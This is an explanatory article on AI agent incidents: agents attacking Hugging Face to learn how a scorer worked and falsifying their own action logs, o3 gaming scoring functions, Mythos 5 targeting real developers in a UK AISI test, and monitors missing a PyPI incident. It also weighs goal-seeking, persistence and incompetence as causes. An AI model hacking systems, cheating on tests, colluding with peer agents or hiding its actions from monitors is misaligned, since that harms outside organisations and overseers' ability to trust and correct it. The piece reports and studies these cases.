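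The agents didn't simply submit the codes, because they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read a record of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents also tampered with records of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, their stated purpose was to fool the scorer, not people.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time quickly joined in. The agents reasoned that the research would help many of them cheat, and they seemed generally inclined to help their peers.

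Better knowledge might still have prevented this attack. If the agents had known that the scorer wouldn't check their methods, they could have submitted the codes and would have had much less reason to break into Hugging Face, but they would still have cheated. Some of their accurate beliefs also contributed to the harm, since agents that correctly recognised their tasks as impossible had the strongest reason to look for another way to pass.

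The investigators couldn't rerun the main model with its beliefs corrected because OpenAI did not give them access to it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. The investigators instead analysed messages and about 1,300 transcripts with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had also taken part in the attack. They warn that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing.

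### How common these incidents are

The rate of misbehaviour depends heavily on the situation. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests. After discovering a fourth that this search had missed, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. The four incidents involved only seven runs, but most of the other transcripts probably gave Claude little opportunity or reason to attack a real system.

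*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off its usual safeguards against hacking. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI found no resulting harm, and a developer rejected the malicious code the model had offered him. The programmer Simon Willison found the behaviour entirely unsurprising given that setup. His point about the test is fair, but the same setup produced no such actions in the other 34 runs.

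METR's results for o3 varied just as widely. The model cheated in 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks, but it cheated in every run of one task from another set. In the second set, o3 could read the entire scoring function, which may have drawn its attention to ways to exploit it.

Published incidents are also a selected group, because companies generally learn about them first and decide what to report. Fortune notes that OpenAI disclosed six in September, which is not enough to establish whether misbehaviour was becoming more common. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. Such logs would make rates easier to estimate if companies also recorded how many runs went well.

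The evidence about models' motives relies heavily on what they write about themselves, which can be misleading. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described its question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic also found that some of its new automated monitors would have missed the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

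### Goal-seeking, persistence and incompetence

Bengio argued in September 2026 that such behaviour comes from training models to imitate human writing and from reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Scientist AI is meant to avoid both kinds of training. After reinforcement learning, models keep acting as if rewards were still coming. A more capable model is better at finding ways to achieve its goals, so Bengio expects that the misbehaviour could get worse unless developers change how they train the most advanced systems.

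His account fits o3 well, since METR thinks the tasks it gave o3 resemble those on which developers reward models for high scores. The account also explains why agents with similar goals would share information. But some of the Hugging Face agents gathered information for the others at the risk of failing their own tasks, which an agent concerned only with its own score wouldn't do. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took that risk. If so, the behaviour still came from training, but seeking a high score was only part of what the agents had learned.

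Anthropic's October report describes a narrower explanation, persistence, in which an agent has no goals beyond its assigned task but has learned too strongly to keep trying. Anthropic found no other goals in its September incidents. It also found that reminding Mythos 5 to leave other systems alone stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more steps since. The model's own activity seemed to make it more likely to keep going.

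Bengio could accept all this as a description of goal-seeking, but the narrower explanation allows a more hopeful forecast. If the agents' only fault is that they don't stop, developers may be able to train it away as models improve. If they don't, persistence will become more dangerous, because a more capable agent can get past more obstacles.

Anthropic has some evidence of progress. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The test therefore doesn't measure how often they would mistake the real internet for a simulation and act harmfully there.

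If incompetence were the main cause, incidents should become rarer as models understand more, and failures should often vary between attempts. Opus 4.7's attack on the wrong company supports this explanation, as does the research model that sometimes stopped and sometimes carried on. But o3 kept cheating after METR told it what the designers wanted, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face already knew they shouldn't.

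Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it found that a model given more alignment training, which rewards good conduct, weighed evidence more fairly on a separate test.
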